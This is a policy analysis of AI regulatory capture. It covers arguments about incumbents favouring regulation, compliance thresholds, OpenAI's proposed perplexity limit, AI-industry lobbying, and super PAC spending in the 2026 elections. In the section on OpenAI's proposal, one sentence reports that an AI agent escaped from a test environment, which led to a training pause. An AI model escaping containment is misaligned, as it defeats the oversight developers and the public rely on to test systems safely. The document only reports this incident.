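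Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believed that AI threatened society, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had in the financial reforms after the 2008 crash. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

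The comparison between AI companies and bootleggers is imperfect. Sunday laws cost bootleggers nothing because they were already breaking the law. An AI company that asks for a safety law would have to obey it, so it gains an advantage only if complying costs its rivals more.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being afraid of where AI was heading. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. California had enacted SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, about two weeks earlier.

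Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 itself hurts start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because it covers start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models but not those that train competing models. Sacks was also complaining about state laws in general, and a start-up that hopes to grow has to plan for laws that do not yet apply to it.

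### Who pays for compliance

To see how much an exemption matters, suppose a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend, say, $10 million a year on staff, audits and reports.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
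| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

A law with no exemption for small companies could ruin the smallest company and barely affect the largest. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A large company that asks for such a law is asking for a slight disadvantage against start-ups, because the smallest companies pay nothing to comply.

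Companies just above the line then bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. They pay 2% of revenue, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company pays. These companies could plausibly challenge the leaders, so the exemption does not completely remove the entrenchment effect. But a cost of 2% of revenue rarely decides whether a company survives, and a fast-growing company may not pay that share for long. Amodei wrote in his reply to Sacks that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

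Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a company can afford. A start-up with sales of $20 million may have raised $2 billion from investors to train its first large model. For that company, $10 million is half a percent of its funds, yet a revenue threshold exempts it, even if its model is as dangerous as any other company's. Legislators could avoid this by basing exemptions on research spending instead.

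Some regulatory costs grow with a company's business. Monitoring how customers use a model costs more as the number of customers grows, and liability also tends to grow with use. A rule that applies only above a certain level of capability affects the leading company first. Licensing is different, because delay can hurt small companies most. A start-up with $120 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month wait for approval, while a large competitor could rely on sales of its existing products. The entrenchment argument is therefore much stronger against the licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 than against the transparency laws that states later passed.

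Google's and Anthropic's positions on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, are evidence against the entrenchment argument, though not much, since they cover only two companies and one bill. Google opposed the bill, while Anthropic came to think that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If low relative costs led companies to favour regulation, Google should have been among the bill's keenest supporters and Anthropic should have been more reluctant. Google's parent, Alphabet, has revenue of roughly $400 billion a year, so a fixed cost of $10 million would be about 0.0025% of it. Anthropic's revenue at the time was well under a hundredth of Alphabet's.

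### Compute thresholds

Many AI laws also use computing power to determine which models they cover. The federal FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Such a threshold is easy to check, and it exempts nearly everyone at first because few companies can afford that much computing.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, however. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's frontier threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, as computing power that only the largest companies can now afford becomes common. He also points out that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models. Developers made those models much more capable through extra training after the main run, which the thresholds did not account for.

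Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year, or roughly fivefold. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations one year takes 2 × 10^25 the next and 4 × 10^24 the year after. The compute threshold would gradually stop covering models as capable as the ones it was meant for.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing the models needed, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

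A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations could still cover Anthropic. Kaplan was describing only most of its models, and a law may cover a developer that has even one model above the threshold. Such a developer could have to publish a safety plan and protect whistleblowers regardless of the size of its other models. But if the law also required a test report for each model above the threshold, the developer could release a frontier model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without having to report on it.

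A compute threshold can also favour established companies in a way the usual entrenchment argument leaves out. Suppose a leading developer can train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, while a less experienced competitor needs 2 × 10^26 to match it. The law then covers only the competitor's model, although both are equally capable. Kaplan's disclosure made this problem easier to see. That was not obviously in Anthropic's interest, since legislators would naturally respond by lowering the threshold.

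Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The rules would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices. A company could not avoid its duties by training more efficiently. Legislators would still have to choose whether to identify the covered companies by revenue, research spending or some other measure, and that choice would again determine who carries the burden.

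### Interests on the other side

Ball, who served in the Trump White House in 2025, is not enthusiastic about conventional regulation, but he has observed that large technology firms have seldom sought new regulatory barriers. If regulation protected them so well from competitors, companies with enormous lobbying budgets should have asked for it more often.

In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that online platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook had already spent heavily on such systems. He also suggested that the standard could vary with a platform's size, which would have softened the effect on small competitors, much as revenue thresholds in AI laws do.

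Companies more often profit by preventing rules than by calling for them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered only a very narrow class of models. Avoiding a rule saves every company money immediately, whereas a company profits from a barrier to entry only if the rule passes and keeps out competitors who would otherwise have succeeded.

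Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends that anyone who distrusts a company's case for regulation be equally sceptical of a company's case against it. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in start-ups that a broad AI law might burden, and Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. Their interests don't refute what they wrote about Anthropic, but they can't fairly dismiss Anthropic's arguments because of its interests.

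Small companies do not always oppose rules either. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, noted that even challengers were asking governments to intervene. One possible reason is that a rule can make every company it covers better off. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a mathematical model of a developer that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both, and the companies then decide how much to invest.

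A safety law can help two companies that are both bound by it, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each company can spend $4 million on safety, and each such investment raises their joint revenue by $6 million, which they split equally. A company that invests pays $4 million and gets back only $3 million, so neither invests. If a law makes both invest, joint revenue rises by $12 million. Each company then receives $6 million and gains $2 million after paying for its investment. Either company could sincerely lobby for this law out of pure self-interest, and customers would get a safer product.

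In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, this requires suitable standards for both companies, and weak standards for the specialist alone can backfire. Microsoft and Google argued that the EU's AI Act should place the heaviest duties on whoever applies a model to a risky task. The finding gives a reason to doubt that the division of duties these large developers preferred was also the safest, though a theoretical model is not enough to settle how Europe should have written its law.

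### Safety arguments for and against oversight

Companies can cite safety as a reason to pass a law or as a reason to wait. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, is concerned about the first use. He argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Because researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, a company could hide a self-serving provision in a popular law. The paper describes harms that captured safety rules are likely to create and criticises several proposed remedies. It is a warning about what could happen, and legislators can act on it without opposing safety rules, for instance by checking whether a small competitor could comply with each provision.

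Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing services dealt with copyright. A company can design its technology to fall outside an existing law, or it can try to influence future law. Yew and Judge count the tests that developers run on their models among the ways to influence future law.

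Developers publish policies promising extra safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and in this context they describe the tests as rigorous. When discussing legislation, the same companies emphasise how immature the tests are. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Amodei's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 called the field's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that together these claims steer governments towards funding research and accepting voluntary standards.

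The two claims can both be true. A test that raises a false alarm one time in five may help a developer decide whether to look more closely at a model, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. If immature tests cannot reliably show whether a model is dangerous, however, a government might reasonably require more safeguards before release. Developers seldom draw that conclusion when they comment on bills. Yew and Judge do not say that the tests are ineffective or that companies developed them in bad faith. Their paper shows how safety work can help a company avoid regulation, which is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

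*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the suspicion that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence that nobody else can match, at least in public comments. It does not rule out influence in private meetings or through data that only the companies have.

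### OpenAI's proposal to limit capabilities

The most recent dispute is over a joint limit on AI capabilities. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

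OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure. It shows how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token (a word or piece of a word) in unseen text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, so a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" in models with a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

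OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a shared limit. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. If OpenAI expects to pause again, it would prefer its competitors to pause too.

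The choice of measure could also help OpenAI. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 112. The one that divides the passage into 140 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token, while the one that divides it into 160 has a loss of 0.7 and so hits a limit of 0.7, although it is no more capable. An uncorrected limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first. Developers could largely correct for this by measuring loss per character. Pachocki himself named comparison between companies as a difficulty.

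A limit on perplexity would also restrain OpenAI's own progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its published figures show that this progress has recently been rapid, and Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Whether OpenAI would gain overall depends mostly on where the first limit is set. A limit just beyond its next model would not restrict it for a while, but one at today's level would let competitors catch up. Constantin notes that the company has not said where the limit would fall. It also has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

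Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures, released Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and rewards a model for good results. Anthropic had an interest in objecting, since a crude limit might restrict it before its competitors, and any delay in agreeing on a measure also delays the limit. It is less clear whether the warning about reinforcement learning served Anthropic. If the company is better at reinforcement learning than its competitors, it would benefit from a limit that did not cover that stage, and in that case Kaplan was arguing against his employer's interest.

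People outside both companies have found evidence for his main objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have done little to slow OpenAI during that period.

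Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the gap using models that anyone can download. Among those models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as frontier capability (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure whether it is true of them, especially if a limit led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

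Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. They agree that developers could game it, for example by training an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high perplexity would make it seem less capable than it was. Larsen and colleagues would use perplexity alongside other measures.

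### Why motive does not settle the matter

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good when the company has a stake in it, because the company might have supported a bad rule too. If a company would endorse a profitable rule 90% of the time whether it was good or bad for the public, its endorsement gives a legislator no evidence either way. If the rule is instead costly to the company, and the company would endorse it 60% of the time if it were good and 10% of the time if it were bad, a legislator who began with even odds should think the rule about 86% likely to be good after the endorsement. The endorsement doesn't make the rule less likely to be good in either case, so a legislator who suspects the company's motives has reason to ignore its support and examine the rule itself.

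In 1986 the chemical company DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, the refrigerants and spray propellants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. Governments agreed to limits in 1987 and later tightened them, and the ozone layer is recovering. DuPont's financial interest was a good reason to check its claims about which substitutes were safe and how quickly industry could adopt them, but CFCs were damaging the ozone layer whether or not DuPont profited from the limits.

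Motive matters more when outsiders can't check what a company tells them. Anyone can verify that a limit on pretraining doesn't restrict reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's employer is irrelevant to that objection. But outsiders cannot easily verify how much a pause cost OpenAI, or whether either company's published loss figures are complete. An agreement based on perplexity would need an independent party to measure perplexity on text the companies had not chosen.

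## How do AI companies spend money on politics, and what have they gained in elections?

AI companies pay lobbyists to persuade current officials. Some companies, and more often their executives and investors, also pay for election advertising. US law makes much of this spending public, but the published totals count different things, so comparing them directly can be misleading.

### Lobbying

A company can lobby through its own staff, hired firms or trade associations. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 federal lobbyists between them, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86.

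OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review by the watchdog POGO. That was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

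From April to June 2026, individual companies reported spending these amounts:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's nearly doubled (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbied on (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

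The second-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to about $4.4 million, but POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the same quarter, so the two counts must include different filings. The growth rates are more reliable than the dollar totals because each rate is calculated from a single count.

A federal lobbying report gives one total for everything the company lobbied on, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $5.9 million concerned AI. These reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, although the most important AI laws so far have come from California, New York and Illinois.

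In *Generative Influence*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists rather than spending. They searched federal reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres and found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on these subjects at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The search missed vaguer descriptions, such as "energy infrastructure" for a data centre. But it also counted a lobbyist who raised AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else.

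Most of these lobbyists did not work for AI developers. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google had 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top 31, which included Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Some clients wanted the opposite of what AI developers wanted. The Recording Industry Association of America, which is fighting to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

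Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings that Tanglis and O'Grady counted, which shows that officials hear mostly from business. Tanglis and O'Grady also write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their count can't establish that lobbying had this effect.

### What disclosure misses

The legal definition of lobbying leaves out much of the work that former officials do for the industry, as well as speeches, testimony and public comments. Rich Glick used to chair the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US electricity grid. His consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in talks over the rules of the grid that serves 13 states and Washington, DC. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that this work does not show up in lobbying data.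 Another trade group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose a former senator and a former member of the House as its chairs.

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many politically active nonprofits don't have to name their donors. Their election spending is known as "dark money". If one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but may not show who funded it. Congress could close this gap, because the Supreme Court has held by eight votes to one that government may require political spenders to name their donors, as the Brennan Center notes.

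A nonprofit can also pay for political advertising that few people would recognise as such. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, spread its message through TikTok and Instagram influencers who did not disclose that the posts were advertising, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). This press release from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project draws on a WIRED investigation of the nonprofit.

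Even super PAC reports can omit who ultimately received the money. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC about two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, voters could see who funded the advertisements but not who made them or what each one cost.

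### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Each had one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Brockman gave as an individual, though journalists often describe the network as OpenAI's. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

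The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, argues that Congress should act while the technology is still young. He denies that the network opposes state laws as such. Supporters of a national law also say that differing state rules would give China an advantage. The donors have a clear interest in the outcome because they own or run companies that the rules would bind.

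Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposed to regulation, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. It does not name its donors, though its head, Brad Carson, says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

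Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it be spent on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections. The gift could still free up other money for elections. If the group had already planned to spend $20 million from other donors on education, it could use Anthropic's money for that work and move the other $20 million to elections without breaking the condition.

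Carson defends the network by arguing that powerful models have benefits and dangers and that developers cannot "just release them into the wild with no government concern". Anthropic also has an interest here, because state safety laws largely require what it already does and its reputation for caution helps it win customers.

The networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future says it supports the final form of New York's RAISE Act, but the networks' most expensive fight was over one of that act's authors.

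### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 Democratic primary would in effect decide the winner. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because, according to CNBC, he had pushed for a stronger version of the act than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed.

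Public First and other groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, of which about $15 million came from Public First, by Stan's figures. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds the two sides' spending together, although OpenAI was not itself the donor on one side and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift on the other.

Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic member of the Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

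Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the group gained no ally in Congress and may not have caused his defeat. Observers expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash almost won him the race. Calvin favours the kind of law Bores wrote, and he leaves out another likely reason for the rise, the $19 million of advertising supporting Bores.

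Bores said the result showed that AI, which people had seen as a minor issue, was "actually at the forefront" (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)). But most voters chose other candidates, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance in polling by Blue Rose Research.

Politicians outside Manhattan may also have been watching the campaign. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning legislators not to push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support those who did. At least one legislator, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. He resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. But election results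 would not show whether the spending had frightened other legislators out of introducing bills.

### The November 2026 results

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

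The network's preferred candidate lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. By Stan's figures, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

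Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own record was mixed. The network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost.

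News reports gave very different totals for the money involved:

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by groups favourable to the industry, excluding nonprofits, as of late October | Rouhandeh |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, primaries included | Stan |
| $112 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, general election only | White |
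| Over $180 million | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $200 million | Money the two networks said they had raised by the end of June | CNBC |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, primaries included | White |

The best figure for AI super PAC spending on congressional candidates is $79 million, from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This is consistent with White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), which attributes $170 million of a $250 million total to crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. Most of the $112 million in White's *Election results* was crypto money, including tens of millions for a single Senate race in Ohio, so it is not a competing estimate of AI spending.

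The $29 million figure in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) is lower mainly because it leaves out Public First and other groups that want stricter rules. The two highest AI-only figures, from CNBC and from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), measure money raised. A network can raise money without spending it, or spend it on things that a count of congressional races omits. For example, Leading the Future funded a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

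### Why the results say little about what the money did

By July, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, as had every candidate Public First Action had supported except Bores. A super PAC can achieve a record like these without changing any votes, by mostly supporting likely winners. For example, if it supports 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 93 wins even if its advertisements have no effect.

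Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, boasted of winning about 92% of its races in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White counts a race as competitive if independent forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning slightly to one side.

Looking only at competitive races removes the easy wins, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November, and a swing like that defeats Republicans regardless of who pays for their advertisements. Super PACs also tend to spend more on friendly candidates who are in trouble, so heavy spending will often coincide with defeat even if every advertisement wins some votes.

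A fairer test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who did not. Suppose Graham did ten points worse than the previous Republican in her state, while Republicans in similar states did nine points worse without AI money. The national swing would explain nearly all of her defeat. The remaining point could be a backlash against the industry or, just as easily, Graham's own weaknesses as a candidate. Separating these explanations would require many more competitive races, which the AI networks largely avoided.

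A win is also weak evidence that voters support the industry's policies when the industry's advertisements barely mention them. In Texas, American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". He won his primary for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would help to "defeat China".

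In October 2026 Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He was referring to a campaign that OpenAI's president had helped fund. The primary and November results partly support his view, at least if the aim was to defeat advocates of regulation or rescue allies in close races.

Spending in safe seats has a different purpose. White argues that crypto super PACs support near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty, and the same reasoning would apply to AI. These representatives will vote on AI bills next year and may be more willing to meet the people who helped them. Crypto's backers spent heavily in 2024, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money, though this does not prove that the spending produced the law. Leading the Future had no comparable success by July 2026. Republicans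 in Congress had by then tried several times to override state AI laws and failed each time.

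## Is there evidence that AI policy has been captured?

Researchers have good evidence that AI companies have access to policymakers, some evidence that they influence policy, and much weaker evidence that they have captured it. A company has access when officials hear its case, and influence when they change their decision as a result. Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture requires that policy shifted away from the public interest, and that the industry sought the shift and helped to cause it. The white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022 is evidence of access, and perhaps of influence, since the final AI Act resembles much of what OpenAI asked for. It would be evidence of capture only if the original draft of the Act would have served the public better.

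Even when an official document discusses a company's argument at length, that may show only that the company had access, not that it influenced the policy. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will help the rule survive a legal challenge.

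### What policy experts think

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results describe how informed outsiders see the industry.

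The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and partnerships |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
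| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |

One common form of agenda-setting was arguing that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Another was keeping the discussion on engineering details, which companies know far more about than their critics do. As an example of information management, interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

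The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, not how well the channel works. The interviewer also gave each expert a list of channels before asking which mattered most, which makes the answers easier to compare but may have prompted some of them. Some results are also dated. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important, but they were speaking more than a year before Leading the Future launched with around $100 million.

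Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. One reason may be that there was little policy to capture, as no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while rules are still being debated.

The interviews also show how hard it is to meet the first part of the strict test, which requires a definite model of the public interest. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. In 15 of the interviews they agreed that regulation should prevent harm, but their other goals varied and included innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment.

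Most interviewees feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them said a regulatory barrier to entry made no sense for models that cost a billion dollars to train, because that cost already keeps most competitors out.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often reporters describe the methods of capture. They listed 27 "mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door, retaliation against whistleblowers and hyping a technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles.

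The 100 articles came from two sources. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from a set collected in a private forum by researchers who had been discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Only the Reuters articles came from around these events, although the team describes all 100 that way in its summary. To choose the Reuters articles, the team searched Google News, kept titles containing words such as "antitrust", "regulat" or the name of a large technology company, picked out the relevant ones by hand, and then sampled from those.

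Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who are worried about capture tend to share articles about it, so the forum articles are almost no use for estimating how common each mechanism is, though they were useful for checking whether the list of mechanisms was complete. The Reuters articles are better for estimating frequency, but they cover large companies and regulation, where one would expect to find companies trying to influence regulation.

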